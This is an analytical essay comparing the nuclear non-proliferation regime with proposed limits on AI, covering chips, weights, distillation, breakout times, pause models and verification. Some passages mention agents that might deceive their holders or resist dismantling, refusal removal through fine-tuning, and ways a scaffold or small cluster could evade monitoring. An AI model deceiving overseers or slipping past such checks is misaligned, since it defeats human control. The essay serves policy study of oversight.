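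If Anyone Builds It says companies build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft devoted its 2025 developer conference to what it called the "age of AI agents". A ban on agency would take away products that people use at work every day, whereas the non-proliferation treaty asked most of its members to forgo a weapon they had never had. Aguirre's line has the same problem to a lesser degree, and it gets worse as the agents on sale become more general and capable. A ban on superintelligence is closest to the treaty in this respect, because no company sells a superintelligence yet.

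Agents may also act against their holders. A government may use a bomb disastrously, but the bomb will not deceive its technicians or resist dismantling. A government that takes this danger from agents seriously has a selfish reason not to build a powerful one in secret, since it could be the first victim. That would make a ban easier to enforce than the nuclear one. But a government that does not believe in the danger would see mainly the advantage over its rivals.

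A developer can also build an agent by accident, whereas nobody accidentally enriches uranium to 90%. Training a model to get good results can produce goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this behaviour may not show in what the system says. A company could then break the rule without knowing it, and could honestly tell an inspector that it had not built an agent when it had.

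## What corresponds to bomb material in AI

If a company can build an agent without meaning to, a regulator can't count on recognising the forbidden system when it appears. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because they mostly monitor bomb material instead of looking for bombs, and a state without that material cannot build a bomb, however good its engineers are. AI regulators would need something comparable to monitor.

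Bomb material can be controlled partly because of physical facts. The nuclear analyst Ankit Panda points out in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that only two isotopes (forms of an element) are suitable for a bomb's core, and that one of the two elements does not occur naturally.

Bomb material is a good control point because it combines five properties. It is scarce, it takes large plants and a lot of time to make, and inspectors can weigh it. Nobody can copy it, so material in one bomb is not available for another. And every bomb needs it, in an amount that physics largely fixes. A bomb design is just as necessary, but it fails as a control point because anyone who has one can copy it.

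No candidate in AI has all five properties.

| Candidate | Scarce? | Slow to make? | Countable? | Impossible to copy? | Always needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb material | Yes | Yes | Yes, by weight | Yes | Yes, in a nearly fixed amount |
| Chips | The best ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but in a falling amount |
| Trained weights | Only while secret | Yes | Not once copies spread | No | Yes |
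| Agent recordings and environments | The best environments | Some are | No | No | Probably, for a good agent |
| Research knowledge | Some of it | Slow to discover, quick to learn | No | No | Yes, to train a new model |

### Chips

Chips are the closest equivalent to bomb material in AI, and Aguirre bases his limits on them. He writes that large amounts of computation, like enriched uranium, are very scarce, expensive and hard to produce. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. He thinks chips would be even easier to manage than uranium because makers can build security into the hardware, as they do in phones that accept only approved software. A manufacturer could design a chip to work only under a current licence, whereas nobody can disable stolen uranium.

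A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. The result of its work ends up in the model's weights, much as the result of a centrifuge's separative work ends up in the enriched uranium. A chip that has finished training one model can start on the next. An inspector who counts only chips therefore knows how much a company could make, but not how much it has already made.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI has no counterpart to bomb material. It describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. Smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips to China on a large scale, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make equivalents. Better algorithms can reduce the need for chips, and a trained model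 is software, which companies have commercial reasons to spread.

So far the supply has stayed concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has only about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers took $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

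Whether a leak of that size matters depends on how many chips a forbidden system needs. Take a model that requires 10^26 operations to train, and assume 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second from an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip:

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million GPU-hours

About 29,000 H100s could train the model in 100 days. If the smuggled chips cost $40,000 each, including a share of the server cost, $3 billion bought 75,000 of them. If those chips performed like H100s and were all in one place, they could train the model in under six weeks.

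They would also be hard to find. The world had the equivalent of around 20 million H100s by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so 29,000 is about one in 700. Most of the total was outside the leading AI companies, so inspecting only those companies would not be enough. The total is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

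### The shrinking significant quantity

The IAEA set a significant quantity for plutonium in the 1970s and still uses it today because the physics has not changed. Panda thinks an equivalent for computing power would be much harder to define, since data, training methods and model design also matter.

This difficulty has already arisen. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. These models used less than a tenth of the computation allowed under Aguirre's initial limit of 10^27. Aguirre had written in 2025 that better algorithms might force the limit down or make the amount of computation largely irrelevant.

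Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute could miss some capable models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead.

Even a lower threshold would go out of date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly ten or more, although the estimates are very uncertain. If it fell threefold each year, the job that took 29,000 H100s would take about 1,100 after three years. If it fell tenfold each year, the job would take 29. The threefold case would be like setting a uranium limit at 25 kg and having to catch less than 1 kg three years later.

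These figures probably exaggerate what a small group with few chips could do, because many improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). For example, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments that measured the compute-equivalent gain of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, over an older design. The gain was about 6 at 10^15 operations and 28 at 10^17, and the researchers extrapolated it to about 91 at the scale of the first Transformers.

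*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities require. He guessed that a model as good as Claude Fable 5.0 would take about 10^26 operations, even with the new methods of 2026. If he is right, chips still constrain the strongest models. But regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more ordinary computing under inspection.

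### Weights

If chips are the centrifuges of AI, weights are the enriched uranium, and they are much harder to control. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in under two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. Copying leaves the original in place, so an inspector can't discover the theft by taking inventory, as they can with plutonium.

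Limits on quantity, such as the 2015 agreement's cap on Iran's uranium stock, don't work for model weights either, because someone with one copy can make as many more as they like. A regime has few options between keeping weights secret and letting them spread.

### Recordings and distillation

Guarding a model's weights does not fully prevent its capabilities from spreading. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and ordinary customer access may be enough to obtain those outputs. The nearest nuclear parallel is a reactor that makes plutonium while it generates electricity. An agent that does a customer's work likewise produces a record of how to do it, which the customer can use to train another model.

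LIMI's training on 78 recordings was distillation, and so was part of Nvidia's training. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, LIMI's finished recordings would cost about $33 and Nvidia's collection about $390,000. Failed attempts would add to both figures, but copying behaviour this way would still cost far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars or more that leading companies may spend on practice environments.

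Distillation may not work if the model being trained is too weak to follow a stronger one's example. A company can also watch for customers who collect outputs in bulk, although it would struggle to tell 78 recordings from normal use. A tool-only regime would stop companies from selling new agents to learn from, but it could not withdraw recordings that people have already published. People could also still distil a legal tool's knowledge and reasoning into their own model.

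Practice environments are a better control point than recordings because the best ones are expensive and mostly private. But they are software, so a single leak could spread them as easily as it could spread model weights.

### Research knowledge

AI companies guard their methods closely. When evaluators studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Its stated reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

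Algorithmic secrets seem to be worth keeping. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not much better than smaller rivals. The AI news site Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements. But researchers can take such knowledge with them when they change jobs, and no inspector can measure how much of it a company has.

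Chips do give regulators some indirect control, because researchers need them to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Research would go about 3.5 times as fast with ten times the labour and the same computing power, and would slow to 35% of its former speed with the same labour and a tenth of the computing power. Both figures depend on assumed exponents for labour and computing power. If those exponents are roughly right, limits on chips would also slow the research that makes those limits obsolete. Limits on chips would do little to stop someone from using a method that is already public.

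### Reactor fuel or weapons-grade metal

A tool-only regime would let people keep models that have already been through pretraining, the most expensive stage of training for most models. Similarly, uranium enriched to 5% for reactor fuel has already undergone 70% of the enrichment work needed for bomb material. How similar the two cases are depends on how much more training it takes to turn the tool into an agent.

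By the earlier estimate, Nvidia's fine-tuning for a competent coding agent added only 0.14% to 0.43% to the training computation. The enrichment formula can convert such shares into equivalent levels of uranium enrichment. The last column shows how much computation remains if the complete agent takes 10^26 operations to train.

| Share of the training still to do | Uranium with the same share of work left | Computation left |
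|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 89% enriched | 97,000 GPU-hours |
| 0.43% | 85% | 300,000 GPU-hours |
| 7% | 30% | 4.9 million GPU-hours |
| 30% | 5% | 21 million GPU-hours |
| 50% | 2.3% | 35 million GPU-hours |

For a competent coding agent, permitting the tool is like permitting uranium that is almost weapons-grade. The 7% row is roughly what GLM-5's long mid-training would suggest. Converting the tool into an agent would have to take about 30% of all the training for the regime to resemble one that permits ordinary reactor fuel.

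That might be true of the leading agents, because their developers use so much reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports relevant data published by Kaplan. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. An inspector who looked only at pretraining would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

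The evaluation settings varied, and the index covers general capability rather than agency. The scores don't show how much computation the later training took, and leading companies usually keep such figures secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a leading agent belongs near the 7% row, the 50% row or somewhere else. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own risks. That shift would also move more of the training into a stage the limit didn't cover.

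The order of training matters as much as the amount. A chatbot that has completed its agent training needs only a scaffold to become an agent, so letting people hold its weights is like permitting stockpiles of weapons-grade metal. A tool-only regime could come closer to the reactor-fuel case by forbidding agent training before release as well as the sale of agents. Regulators would then have to decide what counts as agent training, since reinforcement learning also makes models better at mathematics and other work that tools are allowed to do.

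### Running many agents

A finished bomb needs no more enrichment, but an agent needs chips for as long as it works. Regulators therefore get a second chance to intervene after a tool has been converted, which the nuclear regime lacks. If one GPU can run ten copies of an agent, a million copies need 100,000 GPUs, which is a very large data centre. Someone who secretly converted a tool could easily run ten agents but would struggle to hide a million.

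Computing power already seems to constrain use. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. But that capacity is also growing fast. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares this growth in the capacity to run agents with a 2.6-fold rise in raw computing power. Each unit of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, so a fixed limit on chips would allow more agents every year. Stewart cites an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist worldwide if they ran on cheap models.

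Limits on large data centres would protect against some harms more than others. Anyone trying to replace a country's office workers or run an enormous automated research programme would need so many chips that inspectors could probably find them. Other harms need very few chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that an open-weight model completed difficult computer-security tasks on its own for about $1,000 each. Limits on large data centres would not prevent tasks that cost so little.

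## A breakout time for limits on AI

Proposed limits on AI are of two kinds, and each needs its own measure of breakout time. A tool-only rule lets people keep capable models as long as the models do not act on their own. A capability cap forbids models above a certain level, usually by limiting the computation used in training.

For a tool-only rule, the conversion clock starts when someone decides to turn a permitted tool into an agent. It stops when they have an agent that makes full use of the tool's knowledge and reasoning, so a clumsy agent built from an excellent tool does not count. For a cap, the breakout clock starts when someone decides to exceed the limit and stops when they have a model more capable than the limit allows, whether or not it can act. A government that wanted a very powerful agent might need time for both breakout and conversion.

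### What each clock depends on

| Input | Conversion: tool to agent | Breakout: past a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Essential, since they hold most of the work already done | Useful as a starting point or a teacher |
| Chips | From almost none to millions of GPU-hours | Usually millions of GPU-hours or more |
| Data | Agent recordings, many of them public, and practice environments | Everything that goes into a new general model |
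| Staff | A few engineers, or a leading agent | A team that can manage a large training run |
| Algorithmic knowledge | Mostly published | Determines how much computation the target takes |

The computing part of either time follows the same pattern as the enrichment formula:

computing time = operations still to do / (number of chips × useful operations per second)

A thousand H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, would take about nine and a half months to do 10^25 operations. Unlike the separative work required for a bomb, the number of operations required keeps falling as algorithms improve.

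In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which Karnofsky criticised in 2012, under an earlier name) drafted a treaty based on breakout time. The draft prohibits new training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It also bans keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites, because 16 would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

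The draft lets the world keep its chips so that people can continue using today's AI. Scher and colleagues concede that this could make breakout time too short, because a country that abandoned the treaty would still have its data centres. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise mean that inspectors had to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, until even ordinary consumer computers became dangerous.

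The same draft would do little to slow the conversion of a tool into an agent. Nvidia's shorter fine-tuning run, which turned a small model into a competent coding agent, took roughly 6 × 10^20 operations. That is 6% of the draft's monitoring threshold, and the 16 unmonitored chips could do it in a little over a day. The draft aims to prevent superintelligence rather than agency, so a tool-only regime could not simply adopt its thresholds.

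### A conversion table for AI

No published study gives conversion times for AI like those the IAEA gives for nuclear material. The ranges below are rough estimates made for this comparison, based on experiments but not reported as findings by them. Like the IAEA's figures, they assume a well-prepared violator, with skilled engineers, tested code and all the necessary data. They also assume 1,000 H100s running without interruption. The chips would cost about $40 million at the price used earlier for smuggled chips.

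| Starting system | Estimated time | Main assumptions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight general model with agent training | Hours to 1 week | At the short end, only a scaffold is missing; at the long end, the developer has also trained in limits | Good for scaffolds and refusals, none for limits on planning |
| Hosted general model with agent training | Hours for a customer; no defensible figure for an independent copy | The company does not notice or block the customer's loop | Good for the loop, none for theft |
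| General model trained without agent data | 4 days to 7 months | A complete agent takes 10^26 operations, of which 0.14% to 7% are missing | Fair for small coding agents, thin for leading agents |
| Narrow scientific model | Days for a narrow agent; 1 to 10 months for a general one | The general agent needs a new model of 10^24 to 10^25 operations | Arithmetic only |
| General model at a cap of 10^24 operations | 3 to 9 months to pass the cap | The target is a capability that now takes 10^25 operations | Arithmetic only |

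The one-week figure in the first row is a guess. Testers have removed refusals with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, which takes far less than a week, but nobody has tried to restore a stunted ability to plan.

A customer who turns a hosted model into an agent by building a loop around it can lose the agent as quickly as they built it if the company closes their account. The company has the weights, so it can convert the model as easily as anyone can convert an open one. An outsider would have to steal or distil the model to get a permanent copy, and a distilled copy would probably be less capable than the original. In that case the conversion would never be complete, because the agent would lack the tool's full ability.

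The range for models without agent data is wide because the experiment hasn't been done on a strong model. The same 1,000 chips would need four days if a large model required as small a share of extra training as Nvidia's did. They would need seven months if it required the share that GLM-5's developers gave to mid-training, and about 29 months if this kind of work makes up 30% of leading agents' training.

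A scaffold can't make a protein model understand contracts or write software, so a narrow scientific model is far from being a general agent. But after an afternoon's programming, a general agent could use the protein model as a tool. In that case, a regulator should worry about the general agent, and the time needed to build one doesn't depend on the protein model.

The last row is the only one that measures breakout. A model at the cap has had only a tenth of the training the target needs, so it is much further from its goal than reactor fuel is from bomb material. Breakout takes nine months if the violator continues training the capped model with today's methods, and three months if it starts afresh with algorithms three times as efficient. With 100,000 chips instead of 1,000, the nine months would shrink to less than three days, so a low cap does little to delay a country that keeps large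 data centres.

No inspection schedule could leave governments time to detect and answer a conversion that takes hours.

### Gan's model of a pause

Chips also accumulate while an agreement is in force. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how this would affect a pause between two rival countries. Gan takes several inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that recommends such a pause. In the group's scenario *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. They agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume five years later.

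The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up knowledge the leader has already developed:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. Suppose the gap is 60 points and the follower gains 10 points a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from diffusion. At that speed it would close the gap in six months. But if the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy. With 30 points to go, diffusion adds only 4 points a month, and near the end the follower depends almost entirely on its own research. If its research speed stays constant, the time to catch up is:

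catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ × gap / own research)

In this example δ is 8/60, or 0.133, and the answer is about 12 months, twice the apparent lead. Gan's full model, in which research accelerates, also starts at 12 months, with diffusion supplying 81% of the follower's initial progress. The two agree because Gan chose the diffusion rate to match the AI Futures Project's figure of 12 months.

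If both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. The response window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart.

The window shrinks during the pause even if both countries obey. Neither country's AI improves, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits until month 12, it needs 8.6 months, and at month 24 only 5.7. An inspection system that took ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start, but by month 12 it would detect the cheating only after the follower had caught up.

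This is like freezing a country's uranium stock while letting it build more centrifuges. *Additional research for Plan A* reports a similar objection from Tom Davidson, who calls the idle computing power "dry tinder" because a government could quickly redirect it if the agreement collapsed. One remedy it suggests is to limit capability mainly by capping computing power. In Gan's model, catch-up time would stop falling if computing power stopped growing, though secret improvements in algorithms could still shorten it.

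#### The critical window

The window measures how long a country has to respond, but not whether it would accept the agreement in the first place. To assess that, Gan assigns each country a payoff for each outcome. Surviving is worth 1, and full control of the future is worth another 4, which the countries split evenly unless one breaks out unanswered. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. After subtracting costs, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out unanswered, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances.

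Monitoring produces an average of m findings a month when someone is cheating. The chance of catching the cheat within a window of w months is then 1 − e^(−mw). A country that gets caught falls back to the race and its payoff of 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when:

m × w ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) = 0.383

So the shorter the window, the more monitoring the agreement needs. But each country pays 27 × m for monitoring, and it gains only 1.5 by pausing instead of racing. It will therefore accept no more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. Putting the two conditions together gives the shortest window at which the agreement can work:

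critical window = 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost the countries more than they gain from the agreement. The next table shows how this cutoff depends on the cost of monitoring and on how long a country needs to restart.

| Cost of monitoring | Immediate restart | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
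|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | Never works | Never works | Never works |

(At month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause, the time left equals the catch-up time, so the leader would restart on schedule before a later cheat could overtake it.)

In this model, just enough monitoring to deter a secret programme at the start of the pause would still leave such a programme a 68% chance of success and a 32% chance of being discovered in time. The follower is deterred only because it would lose so much if discovered. A government that feared a successful breakout more than it trusted its rival to make this calculation would want something closer to the IAEA's goal of timely detection. But cutting the chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, and each country would give up 5.2 for a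 gain of only 1.5.

#### How much depends on the inputs

Almost every number in the calculation is an assumption. Three come from the AI Futures Project: the follower's lag, its initial catch-up time, and the 18 months that unrestrained development would take to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring, the growth of computing power and a fixed 12-month window for the follower to respond if the leader cheats. Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence to guide the values of survival and control.

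Some of these choices change the results a lot. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the last workable month is 10.9. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and does all its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost the agreement never works. If both countries do the same safety research during the pause and can verify it, the last workable month moves from 18.9 to 25.5.

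The meaning of "catching up" is also open to dispute. In the baseline, even if the follower cheats from the first day and overtakes the paused leader, the leader still reaches the final level first, at month 39.6, because it restarts on schedule with far more research capacity. The limit of 18.9 months therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps because a country could use it to coerce the other. If only reaching the final level first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

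Gan also tried the scenario's estimates of danger, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. Under these estimates, the threat to restart is not credible at first, because a government would rather fall behind than join such a race. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less deadly, and the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

The date is therefore not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, since it assumes only that the follower does some research of its own and that the supply of chips keeps growing. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, so its supporters would have to show that monitoring will become much cheaper or that chips will stop accumulating.

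### Four months' notice

A country can also leave an agreement openly. The other parties then have nothing to detect, and the notice period is the time they have to prepare. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) derives a notice period from the speed of construction.

Finke imagines an agreement that caps the computation used to train a model. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, buys enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be able to withdraw and resume development before the newcomer overtakes them. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, while the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months. Finke uses the shorter figure and recommends four months' notice.

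That is a month longer than the non-proliferation treaty requires but still fairly short, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

Finke's reasoning is cautious in one respect, because the newcomer would also need time to train its model after the building was ready. But Finke assumes construction will not get faster, and under a lower cap a smaller data centre would be enough, which might take less time to build. Finke also assumes members cannot reliably predict or prevent the newcomer's purchases. With good monitoring of chip sales, they would learn of the danger before construction began and could allow a longer notice period.

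Four months would do less to protect members from one another. A member that has kept its data centres running can prepare a training run during the notice period and start it on the day of withdrawal. In a tool-only regime, it could have agents that same day.

### What inspectors could see

Large training runs need many chips in one place or linked together, and the chips give off heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how well inspectors could find these chips as the limit on computation gets lower. The table's descriptions come from their study, and its last three columns come from the formula above.

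| H100s | Power | Outward signs | Time for 10^24 operations | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers, unusual on so small a building | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
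| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large site, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is trying to hide them. In one small test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a determined government might still hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

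Satellites could therefore help to enforce a cap of 10^26 operations, since a site too small to spot would need most of a year or longer to reach it. They would be nearly useless for enforcing a cap of 10^24, which a site with 1,000 chips could exceed in a month. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the computation needed for a dangerous model moves one column to the left about every two years.

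Inspectors can also follow the chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work for new chips because production is so concentrated. TSMC dominates chip manufacturing, and only three companies make the fast memory the chips need. Older chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI could identify the owners of 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million AI chips it counted from public information. Governments could also demand sales records, and the AI Futures Project estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that they could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips. If a single owner had them all in one place, they could do 10^26 operations in under ten days, but they would be much less dangerous if they were scattered among many owners.

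#### Inside a known data centre

Verifying limits on AI requires knowing what a country's chips are computing as well as where they are, because a data centre that runs permitted models can also train a forbidden one. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not verify rules about such computations today, but could within a few years of serious effort. Satellites and spies can show roughly how much a country is building, but not what its chips are computing. The country would have to let others install monitoring devices in its data centres, and both sides would need a site they trust where they could check the results without exposing secrets.

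*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several ways to do this. An owner could record all the work its chips did, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check that the results matched. If the declared work accounted for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few would be left for a secret training run.

A simpler method is to limit the connections between chips. Training a large model across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a finished model sends and receives only text. Inspectors could allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow links to the outside. The group could then serve users but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Most of these methods still needed years of development when Scher and Thiergart wrote.

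The slow links would do very little to stop a tool from becoming an agent, because a running agent also sends and receives mostly text. The fine-tuning could happen inside one group, since 128 H100s could repeat Nvidia's 400 GPU-hours of training in just over three hours.

#### A scaffold on an ordinary server

The evidence that an AI tool has been converted into an agent may be a short program and a few days of ordinary computing. The AI builders in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark trained a coding agent in twelve hours on four GPUs, well within the 16 chips that even the strict draft treaty leaves unmonitored. Satellites and electricity meters would not detect computing on that scale.

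Research is almost as hard to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers could have used fewer than eight H100s to discover about half of the innovations behind two leading open-weight models. He knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. Of the 28 kinds of monitoring he considers, he expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. That is plausible for a programme with hundreds of staff, but an engineer who converts a downloaded model into an agent at home has no colleagues to report it.

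A company that hosts a model can see much more, because an agent's long, repetitive requests would often show up in its logs. Inspectors with access to the logs could verify that the company was checking for customers who run agents. But Scher and Thiergart warn that monitoring a model's use works only if inspectors know about every copy, which is impossible once the weights are public.

Scher also considers chips that run only models from an approved list. This could catch a model that its owner had fine-tuned, because fine-tuning changes the weights. A scaffold does not change the weights, so an approved model working as an agent would still pass the check.

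## Resistance to conversion by design and by outside control

Inspectors have almost no chance of catching an engineer who adds a scaffold to a downloaded model at home, so a regime may do better to make the conversion harder. Nuclear engineers have worked on a similar problem, called proliferation resistance, since the 1970s. They try to design reactors and fuel plants that would be a poor way for a government to get a bomb, and to work out how much protection must come from treaties and inspections instead.

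### The official definition

Proliferation resistance is usually defined as the "characteristic of a nuclear energy system that impedes" a state's efforts to divert nuclear material, produce it without declaring it, or misuse technology to get nuclear explosives. The definition comes from a 2002 meeting that the IAEA sponsored in Como, Italy, and appears in the agency's report STR-332. Zentner explains in *Nuclear Proliferation* that it separates intrinsic features, which come from the technical design, from extrinsic measures, which come from what states decide and promise to do, such as accepting inspection. The radioactivity of spent fuel is an intrinsic feature because it makes the plutonium inside dangerous to extract. A design feature that makes inspection easier also counts as intrinsic, even though it is useless without inspectors.

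In the IAEA's *INPRO Collaborative Project*, a 2021 manual for countries that assess their own nuclear systems, both are essential and neither is sufficient by itself. The manual also distinguishes resistance from risk. Resistance is how hard it would be to follow a path to a weapon, whether or not the government wants to. Risk depends on that desire too. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe one proposed formula:

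risk = sum over all paths of (L × P × C)

L is the probability that a state chooses a path, P is the probability that it succeeds, and C is the harm that would follow. Suppose a new process halves P, but exporters consider it so safe that they sell it to three times as many countries. If nothing else changes, the total risk rises by half. Zentner warns that a claim of resistance is no reason to relax inspections or export controls.

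### Six measures

The Generation IV International Forum, through which several governments cooperate on the next generation of reactors, sets out a method for comparing designs in *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011). Analysts first list what a state might try. It could secretly divert declared material, secretly misuse a declared plant, do either openly after abandoning its commitments, or copy the technology in a hidden plant. They then rate each path on six measures. The last column of the table gives a possible counterpart for AI.

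| Measure | For a nuclear system | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Skill and handling equipment needed to get past the barriers | Skill needed to write the scaffold or retrain the model |
| Cost | Money and staff | Chips, data and engineers |
| Time | The least time the whole project would take | Conversion time |
| Material type | How useful the material is for a bomb | How good an agent the model would make |
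| Detection probability | Chance of discovery anywhere along the path | Chance that a company, regulator or intelligence agency notices |
| Detection cost | Staff, equipment and money that inspection takes | The same, for checking logs and data centres |

(The Forum's own name for the last measure is "detection resource efficiency".)

The method treats theft separately, under "physical protection", because a thief has fewer resources than a government and doesn't control the plant. Similarly, in AI, whoever holds the weights is in the government's position, while customers and hackers are outsiders like the thief.

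Experts supply most of the ratings. The National Academies found that such scoring methods can look like objective models while resting on judgement, and that officials have rarely used them to make decisions. Some officials particularly distrusted methods that reduced everything to one score. Keeping the six ratings separate avoids that problem, but they still depend on judgement.

### Reprocessing without pure plutonium

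PUREX, the standard way to reprocess spent fuel, produces separated plutonium. Alternative processes leave the plutonium mixed with other elements, and supporters have often presented these as more resistant to conversion. In COEX, the plutonium comes out with uranium. Pyroprocessing, which produces metal, leaves it with uranium, neptunium, americium and curium. The UREX+ family of processes yields various mixtures.

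Bari, Cheng and colleagues (2009), in *Proliferation Risk Reduction Study of Alternative Spent Fuel Processing*, applied the Forum's method to all three. They found very little extra resistance when a state could already design and run a reprocessing plant. While the state was under inspection, an attempt to separate pure plutonium might be easy to detect. Once it had abandoned its commitments, it could convert the plant in a few days to a few weeks if its engineers had already learned the additional chemistry. Bari and colleagues thought the IAEA or the Security Council could easily need that long to negotiate a response.

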